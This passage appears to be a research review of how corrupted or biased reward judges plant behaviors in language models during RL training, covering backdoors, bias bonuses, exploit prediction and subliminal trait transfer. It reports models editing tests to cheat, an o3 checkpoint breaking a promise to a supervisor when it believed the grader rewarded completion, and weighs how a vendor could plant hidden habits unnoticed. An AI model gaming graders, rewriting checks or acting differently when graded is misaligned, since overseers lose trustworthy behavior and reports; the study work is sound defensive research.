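No one appears to have poisoned a language-model judge that reads rubrics and then trained a policy against it in a published experiment. The closest recent work on a poisoned scorer concerns images. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) poisoned the preference data used to train image generators so that a trigger in the prompt would make a chosen concept appear in the picture. In some tests, they trained a reward model on this data and then trained the generator against that model with a version of GRPO. In others, they trained the generator directly on the preference pairs with a version of DPO. The highest success rate across both methods was 96.88%.

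Duan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning amplifies a small bias in the reward model, because each update makes the favored concept more common and gives the model more of it to reward. This argument fits the arithmetic of GRPO and suggests that transfer may be easier than the 2023 results implied. But their reward models give each image a single score and don't apply written criteria. A judge working through a checklist might dilute the bias, since most of the points would still depend on the legitimate criteria.

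*MirageBackdoor* (2026) describes an attacker who controls the whole training process. The attacker first teaches a language model the behavior through supervised training, then trains it with GRPO, rewarding the correct answer on normal prompts and the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger is present. This gets around both obstacles, but an explicit formula sets the reward, so the design doesn't involve a corrupted judge. The attacker is more like a vendor selling a finished model than one selling tasks.

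An attacker may not need to tamper with the scorer. *Backdoors in RLVR* left the answer checker unaltered and added 200 prompts that each combined a checkable problem with a harmful request, so that refusing the request also meant losing the reward for the problem. With the trigger, the share of harmful responses from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 14% to 67% after training on mathematics. The number of poisoned prompts mattered more than their share of the data, since 200 worked about equally well in training sets of different sizes.

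This attack also depended on what the policy already did. The 200 prompts were selected from a larger pool, partly by keeping only those where other open models had sometimes both solved the problem and complied with the request. Without that filter, success on one benchmark fell from 59% to 9%. A vendor could run the same kind of check before choosing a behavior to plant. However, the trigger was a long set of instructions, which a person reading the prompts would probably notice.

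*Backdoors in RLVR* also repeated Rando and Tramèr's method for comparison and found it the least effective of the three routes tested. Supervised training needed only about 50 examples to match the effect of the 200 prompts. Corrupting a reward model therefore seems to be a hard way to plant a jailbreak. That may not apply to a harmless habit, which the policy hasn't been trained to resist.

Evidence is mixed on whether later training with a clean grader removes a planted behavior. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) took a model with a backdoor and trained it with GRPO on 200 clean customer-service tasks, none of which contained the trigger. The backdoor survived because the reward for completing the task never penalized it. Duan and colleagues found the opposite with an image generator that supervised training had taught to draw Donald Trump when asked for a joker. Clean reinforcement learning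 on various joker prompts gradually weakened the association. The results probably differ because Duan and colleagues' clean prompts contained the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't include it on purpose, so later training is more likely to weaken a backdoor tied to a common word than one tied to a rare string.

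## Experiments that train a model against a judge with a known flaw

Researchers can study how a flawed judge changes a policy by adding a flaw on purpose or by measuring an ordinary judge's mistakes before training. Either way, they know what to look for in the policy's answers. Two groups did this in 2026, and their experiments give the best evidence so far on which behaviors a policy learns from a language-model judge and how quickly.

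### A bonus for one feature

Wang and colleagues built a training environment called CHERRL in which they control the judge's bias. One judge scores each answer against the rubric, which gives the clean reward. Another judge looks only for a single chosen feature and returns 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not. The policy trains on the proxy reward:

proxy reward = clean reward + α × feature bonus

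In the main runs, α was 0.5. The clean reward lies between 0 and 1, so the feature is worth half as much as the entire rubric. An answer that earns half the legitimate points and has the feature scores the same as a perfect answer without it. Wang and colleagues wanted to imitate accidental biases, but someone could plant a behavior the same way by adding one heavily weighted criterion.

The four features were certain words, a warm tone, praise for the answer itself and a fixed layout. On VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, the favored words were "empower" and related words, and the layout had three parts. On HealthBench, the favored phrase was a closing "feel free", and the warm tone was a polite or reassuring ending.

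Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on all eight combinations of dataset and feature, using Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. The policy learned the feature in six. In the table, the onset is the step at which the proxy reward had diverged from the clean reward and the feature had become common among the top-scoring answers. They calculated the onset with 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The thresholds for the gap in reward correspond to 16% to 24% of all answers earning the bonus, so the policy must have started learning the feature earlier. The benchmark is IFBench, a test of instruction following, for the VerInstruct runs and HealthBench itself for the medical runs.

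| Training data and feature | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 | 301–443 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct, tone | None | | |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 36.1 |
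| HealthBench, layout | None | | |

Without a bonus, training on VerInstruct raised the benchmark score from 31.7 to 33.3, and training on HealthBench raised it from 42.8 to 47.4. Every policy that learned a feature scored lower than the policy trained on the same dataset without a bonus. The three trained on VerInstruct scored lower than even the untrained model, which a developer would notice at once.

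The medical results are more worrying because the policies that learned the "feel free" closing and the warm tone still scored slightly higher than the model before training. A developer who compared scores before and after training would see a small improvement. They would have to train a second policy with a clean grader to discover that the flawed grader had reduced the gain by 3 or 4 points. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, the warm-toned policy scored 10.7 and the policy trained with the clean grader scored 10.6.

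The clean judge is also a language model, so it may have biases of its own. Two members of the team rescored answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. That is close enough to follow the overall trends in these runs.

A subtler criterion would probably lower benchmark scores less, since the policy would gain less by sacrificing quality for it, and it might not take much longer to learn. For the words on HealthBench, the onset came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. For the layout on VerInstruct, the same bonuses gave onsets at steps 316, 301 and 262. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 thus cut the time to onset by less than half, as one would expect from an algorithm that rescales the rewards in each group. However, one planted point in a rubric with ten legitimate points corresponds to a bonus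 of 0.1, and Wang and colleagues did not test a bonus that small.

### Why some features spread sooner

Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy discovers a feature sooner if the feature already tends to accompany good answers. They measure this with an odds ratio, using answers from the first 60 steps:

odds ratio = odds that a good answer has the feature ÷ odds that another answer has it

A good answer here is one with a clean reward above 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers. Ordinary training then makes the feature more frequent, along with whatever made those answers good, so the bonus has more instances of it to reinforce.

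The six runs fit this explanation fairly well. On VerInstruct, the odds ratio was 1.09 for the words, 0.86 for the layout and 0.53 for self-praise. On HealthBench, it was 1.02 for the tone, 0.91 for the words and 0.57 for self-praise. On both, features with higher ratios had earlier onsets. Across all six runs, the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about 6% of the time. Self-praise also accounts for the two lowest ratios and the two latest onsets, so much of the pattern depends on one feature.

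The runs with other bonus sizes weaken the case for this relationship. Wang and colleagues conclude that it holds at every size, but they tested only two settings, the layout on VerInstruct and the words on HealthBench. With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the layout had the higher odds ratio, yet its onset came almost 200 steps later. The relationship may still hold within a dataset, where the original six runs fit it perfectly.

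An odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is. A phrase that appears in 1% of both good and bad answers has a ratio of 1, as does a phrase that appears in 50% of both, but the policy would earn the bonus 50 times as often with the second. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two features the policy never learned were too rare. Frequency may also explain some of the differences among the other six.

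They also found that the features spread at different speeds after onset. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps, but the layout on VerInstruct spread much more slowly. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus, while the words on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps with the standard bonus. To find out why, they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature 300 times. It produced the words every time, the tone 98.7% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the layout only 66% of the time. A rigid three-part structure is apparently hard for a small model to write.

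Only one feature was hard to produce, so the evidence that harder features spread more slowly comes from a single case. The pattern is still plausible, and it suggests that stock phrases are easier to plant than anything that requires planning the whole answer.

### Traits that spread without a bonus

A policy can also pick up a habit that earns no points at all, if the habit goes along with answers that do. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads under natural selection. For a trait that anyone can read off the answer, the equation reduces to

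change in the trait's average level = covariance of (weight, trait)

The weight is an answer's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. Suppose 10% of answers have a trait, and an update makes those answers 1.2 times as likely on average. The share rises to 12%, whether or not the grader scored the trait. If no answer has the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread.

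Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer attributed to another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestion was right at least half the time during training, the final model followed almost every wrong suggestion on a separate test. When it was right 25% of the time or less, which is no better than guessing among the four options, changing the suggestion had almost no effect on the final model's answers.

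The team also found that the equation closely matched the measured changes, which is expected because the equation is true by definition. It can't forecast a training run because it uses probabilities from after the update. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another mathematical framework, intended to identify the training pressures that make a trait more common.

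The arithmetic experiment suggests that someone could plant a behavior without changing the grader. For example, a vendor could write medical tasks in which one brand of painkiller is nearly always the right choice, and a policy trained on them might learn to recommend that brand in general. Every criterion would be accurate and the judge would apply it correctly, so a buyer would have to look at the mix of tasks to notice anything wrong.

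### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

Lyu and colleagues relied on flaws that mathematics judges already have, such as accepting a single bracket as an answer, instead of adding a bonus. Before training a policy, they tried to predict which of 14 such patterns it would exploit first.

The prediction multiplies two rates. Propensity is how often the policy produces a pattern before training, and the false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts that pattern as correct. Their product is the pattern's exposure:

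exposure = propensity × false-positive rate

The expected number of rewards a pattern earns per training step is its propensity (the share of the policy's answers that contain it) times its false-positive rate (how often the judge accepts it) times the number of answers per step, which was 256 in these runs. A pattern with a propensity of 2% and a false-positive rate of 61% earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern with a propensity of 1% and a false-positive rate of 90% earns 2.3. The policy should exploit the first pattern sooner because it earns more rewards, even though the judge is worse at rejecting the second. Lyu and colleagues tested a similar case, in which a false claim of authority competed with a bare assertion that the answer was correct. The claim of authority won in both runs, despite its lower false-positive rate.

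Lyu and colleagues' policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced the patterns so rarely that even a judge that accepted all of them would have given fewer than 0.03 rewards per step. They therefore made the patterns more common by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the worthless strings. They trained three versions of the policy this way, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third.

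They then ran 36 main training runs of 300 steps each, using seven judges. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of test answers that used it and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points on two tests in a row. This happened in 12 runs. The team also ran four runs in which a rule blocked one pattern, and six in which the fine-tuning data contained only two patterns. The table shows how often each measure picked out the pattern that the policy exploited first.

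| Measure | Main runs with exploitation (12) | One pattern blocked (4) | Two patterns only (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The blocked and two-pattern runs overstate the advantage of exposure, because Lyu and colleagues chose cases where exposure disagreed with one of the simpler measures. The 12 main runs are a fairer comparison, although they started from only three versions of the policy. In five of these runs, the winning pattern had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate. The false-positive rate alone still helps predict which patterns a policy might exploit at all. In the 24 runs with the team's four main judges, it ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure.

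The other 24 main runs showed no exploitation. Three of these used the policy without any planted strings, and 12 used easy problems. The remaining nine used hard problems. In eight of those nine, every pattern started below 1.92 rewards per step, the lowest rate at which any pattern took over in the main runs. Of the 13 runs on hard problems in which a pattern started at or above this rate, 12 ended in exploitation.

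Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the starting step was about 280 divided by the number of rewards per step, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. Exploitation began somewhat earlier in the two-pattern runs than this formula predicts, but all six fell within the range the team had recorded in advance.

In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern later replaced the one that won first. Once most answers in a group use the winning pattern, the group's average reward approaches the rate at which the judge accepts that pattern, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still gain. Exposure on the starting policy can't predict this later change. A developer who patches the predicted flaw should measure the policy and the judge again, since in two of the blocked runs the policy switched to another pattern within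 80 steps.

### Hard prompts and easy ones

The policy exploited patterns only on problems it usually failed. Lyu and colleagues had the original policy try each problem eight times. They put the problems it solved once or twice in a hard set and those it solved five to seven times in an easy set. In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard set but not on the easy one. The reverse never happened, even though some patterns on the easy set began with as many as 9.4 rewards per step.

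GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, which explains much of this. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones. If a judge accepts two answers in a group of eight, each gets an advantage of 1.62, but if it accepts five, each gets only 0.72. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would still give an accepted answer about twice as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

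The judge also accepts ordinary attempts more often on easy problems. A pattern that it accepts 61% of the time therefore does far better than an ordinary attempt at a hard problem but slightly worse than an ordinary attempt at an easy one, so training on easy problems tends to discourage the pattern. Lyu and colleagues adjusted exposure for this by subtracting the acceptance rate of ordinary answers, and the adjusted score ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones 99.3% of the time. The two sets of problems also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

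This result doesn't carry over directly to a planted criterion. A bracket or a false claim of authority replaces the solution, so it raises the reward when honest solutions usually fail. A planted point for naming a brand of painkiller is added to an honest answer's score, and it matters most on easy prompts, where answers often tie. A lab that drops its easiest tasks may therefore weaken the effect of a planted criterion but strengthen the incentive to give worthless answers. CHERRL could test this, since it adds its bonus to an honest score, but Wang and colleagues did not separate their prompts by difficulty.

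### Behavior the policy already shows

Both sets of experiments suggest that a planted criterion works best for behavior that the policy already shows occasionally. A vendor could sample answers from open models beforehand and pick a feature based on how often it appears.

Suppose 2% of a policy's answers already contain a certain phrase, and the judge gives credit for it 98% of the time. With 256 answers per step, the phrase would be rewarded about 5 times per step if it earned credit on every prompt. If it earned credit only on the vendor's prompts, and those were 5% of the total, it would be rewarded about 0.25 times per step, and the timing formula would predict onset after more than 1,000 steps. That is longer than the experiments lasted, but shorter than the final stage of training DeepSeek-R1. A phrase that already appeared in 20% of answers would be rewarded about 2.5 times per step,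 even if the vendor supplied only 5% of the prompts. These figures are only a rough guide, because they extend a formula fitted to one small model and to patterns that replace the whole answer.

If the lab first fine-tunes on the vendor's example solutions, just a few altered ones may raise the propensity. In Lyu and colleagues' two-pattern runs, 60 or 76 altered examples out of 2,000 were enough.

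In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that examples of cheating can enter training data by accident. The models solved arithmetic puzzles by editing a program, and could cheat by changing either the puzzle or the test that checked the answer. The grader was ordinary code, not a model judge. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat.

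Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of those passed by cheating. During reinforcement learning, two of the larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%, while Llama 3.1 8B did not learn to cheat.

The examples also seem to have influenced how the models cheated. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the function that checked the answer, one of the tricks o4-mini had used. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat without examples, changed the puzzle's target number instead. A buyer that screens a vendor's example solutions with the vendor's own grader would keep the ones that cheat, as Khalifa and colleagues' filter did.

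### Policies that try to please the grader

Exposure assumes that a policy produces features at a fixed rate until rewards change that rate. A more capable policy might instead work out what its grader prefers and deliberately produce it. Reward-seeking is the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It differs from reward hacking because a model can learn a trick that scores well without having any concept of a grader.

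*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to measure reward-seeking. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred double quotation marks in code and said the developer's leaders preferred single ones. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. A reward-seeking model will use double quotation marks more often when it believes the grader prefers them, even though it also believes the leaders prefer single ones.

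The team applied this to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests and three features of style, the checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. Their responses to conflicts between users, company leaders and a fictional EU law changed much less.

The same thing happened in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool but needed the tool to finish the task. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

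Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they knew had been trained to please the grader, the user or the company's leaders. It correctly identified whom each model was trained to please on short Python tasks, but on three other tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests. That training raised gpt-oss-120b's average shift toward the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15.

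The evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes from a single training run, and the effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect and did not find it. The project used Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The failed replication is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results.

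A reward-seeking policy could adopt a planted preference without first producing the preferred behavior by chance. In one published example, an o3 checkpoint found a grading script among its files and added unrelated code because the script checked for it. A policy that learned of a planted criterion in a similar way could start to satisfy it at once, even if it originally had almost no tendency to do so. It might also apply the preference to other vendors' tasks if it believed all graders shared it. No published experiment has tested this with a planted criterion.

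An attacker might not need to change the grader. The invented documents changed the models' behavior by describing what a grader supposedly rewards, so slipping similar documents into a lab's training data might have the same effect. This would be hard, though, because Højmark and colleagues trained each copy on about 20 million tokens of these documents and nothing else.

A habit acquired this way might be less useful to the attacker. A reward-seeking model has a reason to show it only when it believes a grader is present, so the habit could fade in ordinary use but remain visible in the developer's tests. The model might also mention the grader's supposed preference in its written reasoning. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints discussed graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted on the grader's apparent wishes in 39% to 42%, so reading the reasoning would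 miss some cases.

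## Experiments in which the judge's preference leaves no visible trace

A bonus for the phrase "feel free" produces answers that contain it, so a developer who reads them can see the habit. But a judge might also pass on a trait through answers unrelated to it. Two studies in 2026 tested this by having a model write meaningless lists, scoring the lists with a judge that had a favorite animal, and checking whether the model's own favorite changed. Both build on research into subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that never mentions it.

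### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues first reported subliminal learning in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup. A teacher model gets an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues short sequences of numbers. The experimenters throw out any reply that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher and is never given the instruction, but after training it often names the owl as its favorite animal. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the original study found this reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B.

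The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that had a preference for cats. A student named the cat 3% of the time when all its weights could change freely, and 87% of the time when it was trained with a rank-1 adapter, which allows only a very restricted change to each block of weights. The restriction made the side effect much stronger, even though developers often restrict training in such ways to avoid side effects.

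*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) summarizes the original study's theory of why the shared base model matters. If the student starts close to the teacher, a small update that makes it imitate the teacher's numbers also tends to move it toward the teacher's trait. In a model with a different base, the same numbers depend on different weights, so there is no particular reason to expect the update to affect the trait.

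The rule has exceptions. Feng and colleagues found some weak transfer between different base models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) notes that a trait can pass between models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. But ordinary text may not hide the trait completely, since later checks of such data found traces that people and language models could often spot.

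In all these cases, the student copies text that the teacher wrote, whereas a grader only scores text that the policy wrote. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method closer to grading, called on-policy distillation, in which the students write their own answers and the teacher supplies only the probability it gives to each token. The teachers were copies of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to give harmful answers on a narrow kind of task. After training on harmless prompts, the students gave misaligned answers 67.2% of the time on average, compared with 6.7% for the original model. When the prompts were mathematics problems, they did so 24.5% of the time. Removing the students' misaligned answers before each update did not weaken the effect.

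The trait can therefore pass from teacher to student without the teacher's own words. But a probability for every token contains far more information than a grade, which is one number for the whole answer.

### A judge that picks between number lists

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, reduced the signal to one choice per prompt. The student and the judge were separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The student, which had no instruction about animals, wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge's instructions said that it loved cats, lions or pandas. It didn't write a verdict. Instead, the team calculated how probable each list was as the judge's own output, repeated this with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", and subtracted:

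score = log-probability with the animal instruction − log-probability with the neutral instruction

The highest-scoring list became the preferred answer in a DPO pair and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected answer.

The subtraction matters because a list's probability depends almost entirely on things unrelated to animals. Suppose list A has a log-probability of −40.0 with the neutral instruction and −40.3 with the cat instruction, while list B has −44.0 and −43.8. A judge that compared the full log-probabilities would choose A by a wide margin under either instruction. After the subtraction, A scores −0.3 and B scores +0.2, so the judge chooses B, and the label depends only on the effect of the cat instruction. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that subtracting a neutral judge would remove 96% to 99.6% of the judges' effect in their experiments.

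After training, the team asked each student for its favorite animal in many versions of a five-option multiple-choice question. They also trained students on the same pairs with the labels reversed. The table shows how much the probability of choosing the judge's animal changed, presumably in percentage points, relative to a control student trained on a neutral judge's choices. The last column is for students that learned from number lists written by an animal-loving teacher, as in the original subliminal learning experiments.

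| Animal | DPO on the judge's picks | DPO on reversed picks | Gap between the two | Copying a teacher's lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | +6.52 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | +1.40 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | +4.64 |

One choice per prompt was clearly enough to shift the student's stated preference for cats and lions, but it had almost no effect for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues compare the gap with the last column and report a larger effect than in ordinary subliminal learning for cats and lions. However, the gap counts the shift in both directions, while the last column counts only one. The effect in the first column is larger than in the last for lions but slightly smaller for cats.

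According to the abstract, the effect also strengthens over repeated rounds of training. This was true when students copied the preferred lists, though the gaps were small. With DPO, the gap shrank in the second round for all three animals, to 8.24 for cats, 9.58 for lions and 0.18 for pandas. The team had chosen animals for which the judge already showed some preference, and a version of the scoring that gave more consistent results. These choices are reasonable for showing that the effect exists, but they make its size hard to generalize.

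An ordinary grader has no reason to subtract a neutral score, but a dishonest supplier of preference labels could do it because the buyer receives only the finished pairs. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* introduced a related method that keeps the pairs in an existing preference dataset that best fit a hidden instruction, so the supplier would not have to change any labels.

A buyer has some defense against this, because the same fit between the instruction and the data can reveal the instruction. Hu and colleagues search for the instruction that best explains a dataset and have a model put it into words. Their method identified the hidden animal in 18 of 20 attempts on number lists and reliably detected the instruction behind selected preference pairs.

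In a more realistic test, Magistrali and colleagues showed the judge two lists and had it answer with a letter. The prompt told the judge to choose the list that better reflected its "inner preferences". If the trait had passed through, the student trained on the judge's picks should have favored the animal more than the student trained on reversed picks on well over half of the questions. When the animal appeared only in the judge's instructions, this happened on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. When the judge was an already biased model from Cloud and colleagues' study and also received the instruction, the figures were 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but only 2% for cats. The picks clearly changed the students, but often in the opposite direction to the judge's preference.

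### One judge's full score

Kim and Choi tested whether a trait can pass from the judge to the student in GRPO when the reward is the judge's full score, without subtracting a neutral score. The students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of either invented words or numbers such as 3.14. The judge was the student's base model, given a favorite animal through instructions or fine-tuning. Each list's reward was its log-probability under the judge. Lists that broke the format or contained either animal's name got the lowest reward in their group. Each run lasted 80 steps, with eight lists per prompt.

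Training on such rewards changes a student in many ways that have nothing to do with the judge's animal. To separate these out, Kim and Choi ran the experiments in pairs. Two students started from the same weights and saw the same prompts, but one judge loved elephants, for example, and the other loved tigers. For each student, the team measured the log-probability of "elephant" minus that of "tiger" in 40 sentences about its preferences. The effect is

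S = ½ × (change in the elephant judge's student − change in the tiger judge's student)

The 48 settings combined two students, two ways of giving the judge its animal, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Two settings dropped out because the untrained student wrote too few valid lists. In 17 of the remaining 46, the students moved toward their judges' animals at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning that about one in 20 of these findings should be a false alarm. Six of the 17 used lists containing only numbers. Kim and Choi count an 18th setting under their looser 10% threshold. Ten settings remain at the 10% threshold under a stricter correction that allows for any dependence among the settings. No setting showed a statistically significant shift away from the judge's animal.

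The shifts were small. S averaged 0.035 across the 18 settings, so the ratio of the two animals' probabilities differed between the two students by a factor of e^(2 × 0.035), or about 1.07. If one student were equally likely to name either animal, the other would choose its judge's favorite about 51.7% of the time. Across the settings, the factor ranged from about 1.02 to 1.18. These figures may be low, since S was 1.3 to 5 times larger in the eight settings that the team measured with more precise arithmetic.

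The best evidence that the judge's animal caused the shift comes from an experiment on the reward. In two settings, Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges and split the reward into the part the judges shared and the part on which they differed. Training on the shared part alone moved the students about as far from their starting point as training on the full reward did, but S fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one setting and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other. Doubling the part on which the judges differed did not reliably increase S.

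In one of the 18 settings, a careful reader could have noticed a trace of the judge's preference. The judges in that setting preferred warblers and slugs, and early in training 13% to 18% of Qwen's lists contained words such as "squishy" and "slithery", which the judge that preferred slugs rewarded. This doesn't affect the results from the other 17 settings.

### The four stages

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, each of which can fail.

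Emission means that the judge's animal affects its scores. Comparing judges that had different animals with judges that shared one showed emission in 45 of the 46 settings. When scoring invented words, judges favored strings with letters from their own animal's name. When scoring numbers, they favored larger or smaller values depending on their animal, but this bias was unrelated to the animal's real size.

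Much of this bias comes from the animal's name itself. Changing the judge's instruction from "You love" to "You hate" left most of the bias in number size. The team trained students with each version of the instruction in six settings. The student moved toward the judge's animal in five settings when the judge loved it, in three when the judge hated it, and in two when the judge had merely read about it. "Preference" is therefore only a loose description of what the student picked up, and someone who gave a judge an opinion to pass on could easily produce the opposite one in the student.

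Absorption means that reinforcing the lists the judge favors makes the student more likely to name the animal. This depends on the student's weights as much as on the judge. Across 35 settings, absorption measured before training correlated at about 0.5 with the eventual shift, so it is a useful but far from reliable predictor.

Transfer happens when these small pushes add up over the run. They may not add up, because the student's lists change as it learns, and the same scores can start to push the other way. In one setting that Kim and Choi extended to 160 steps with a constant learning rate, S peaked at 0.100 near step 48 and fell to 0.018 by the end. The results also varied so much between pairs of runs that researchers can learn almost nothing about a setting from a single pair, and an attacker gets only one run.

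A change in behavior means a change in the student's actual answers. The team sampled answers in 12 settings, and the choice of animal moved in the judge's direction in two of them, by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points. Neither result is statistically significant after correction for the 12 tests. One reason the answers changed so little is that a shift can occur without affecting the form of the word that the student would use. In a setting with a fairly large S, the capitalized "Sloth" that would open a direct answer did not become more likely.

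### Judges built on another model

The judges so far had the same base model as their students. Kim and Choi repeated all 46 settings with the models swapped, so that judges built on Qwen scored Llama students and judges built on Llama scored Qwen students. No setting met their threshold. They also repeated eight of the successful settings with judges built on two larger models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen. None of those 16 combinations met the threshold either, including those in which the judge came from the student's own model family.

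These judges had a measurable bias toward their animals, but they favored different lists. On the same lists, the score differences caused by the animals had a correlation of at most 0.12 with those of the student's own judge. The precision-weighted average S was 0.0021 with judges from the other family (95% interval −0.0010 to 0.0052), compared with 0.0161 with the original judges. A small effect remains possible, but it is probably less than a third of the original.

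This is a serious obstacle for an outside attacker. A vendor can download Qwen and build a judge on it, but it can't do that with a lab's unreleased base model. Most of the rubric experiments also used a judge and a policy with different base models. *Rubrics as Rewards* used GPT-4o-mini to grade a Qwen policy, and CHERRL used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge to grade a 4-billion-parameter policy. A lab that uses one copy of a model to grade another is more exposed.

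### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

A favorite animal is harmless, so Kim and Choi also gave judges dispositions that a developer would not want. In the instructions, they told one judge that it loved being rude and its partner that it loved being polite. The other pairs of judges were harsh and gentle, and persuasive and neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. Each of the 12 settings had 40 pairs of runs.

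The table shows the effect size at the end of training. A positive number means the students moved toward their judges' dispositions, and an asterisk marks results that passed the team's threshold.

| Student and type of list | Rude vs. polite | Harsh vs. gentle | Persuasive vs. neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, invented words | −0.06 | +0.07 | +0.10 |
| Llama, numbers | −0.01 | +0.10 | +0.51* |
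| Qwen, invented words | +0.20 | +0.95* | +0.42* |
| Qwen, numbers | −0.57* | +0.62* | −0.41* |

Six settings passed, but in two of them the students moved away from their judges' dispositions. A Qwen student that wrote numbers for a rude judge ended up describing itself as more polite than its partner. With invented words, rudeness transferred midway through the run, but the shift was no longer statistically clear by the last step.

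The effect size of 0.95 is the average shift divided by the variation between pairs of runs, so it measures how consistently the student became harsher, not how harsh it became. The practical change was tiny. Kim and Choi used probabilities to calculate which of two self-descriptions each student would choose, and the choice moved toward the judge's preference in three settings, all with Qwen, by at most one percentage point. They did not test whether the students wrote ruder replies to users.

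Kim and Choi call this a safety risk in standard GRPO. Their results show that an unwanted disposition can affect a student through scores alone. But a saboteur who wanted a rude model could not have reliably predicted whether the judge would make it ruder or more polite. Absorption predicted the initial direction of change in nine of the 12 settings, but two of those nine later reversed.

### Whether a rubric judge could do this

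If a real grader did pass on a trait this way, the buyer's usual checks would miss it, because neither the rubric nor the graded answers would contain anything wrong. The judge's comments might not reveal it either. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes AI graders that picked the best of several mathematical proofs and were substantially biased by the proofs' labels. No grader gave a label as a reason for its choice in any of the 1,500 sets of visible comments. The published examples of these comments are brief progress notes, though, and a judge that had to justify each score might reveal more.

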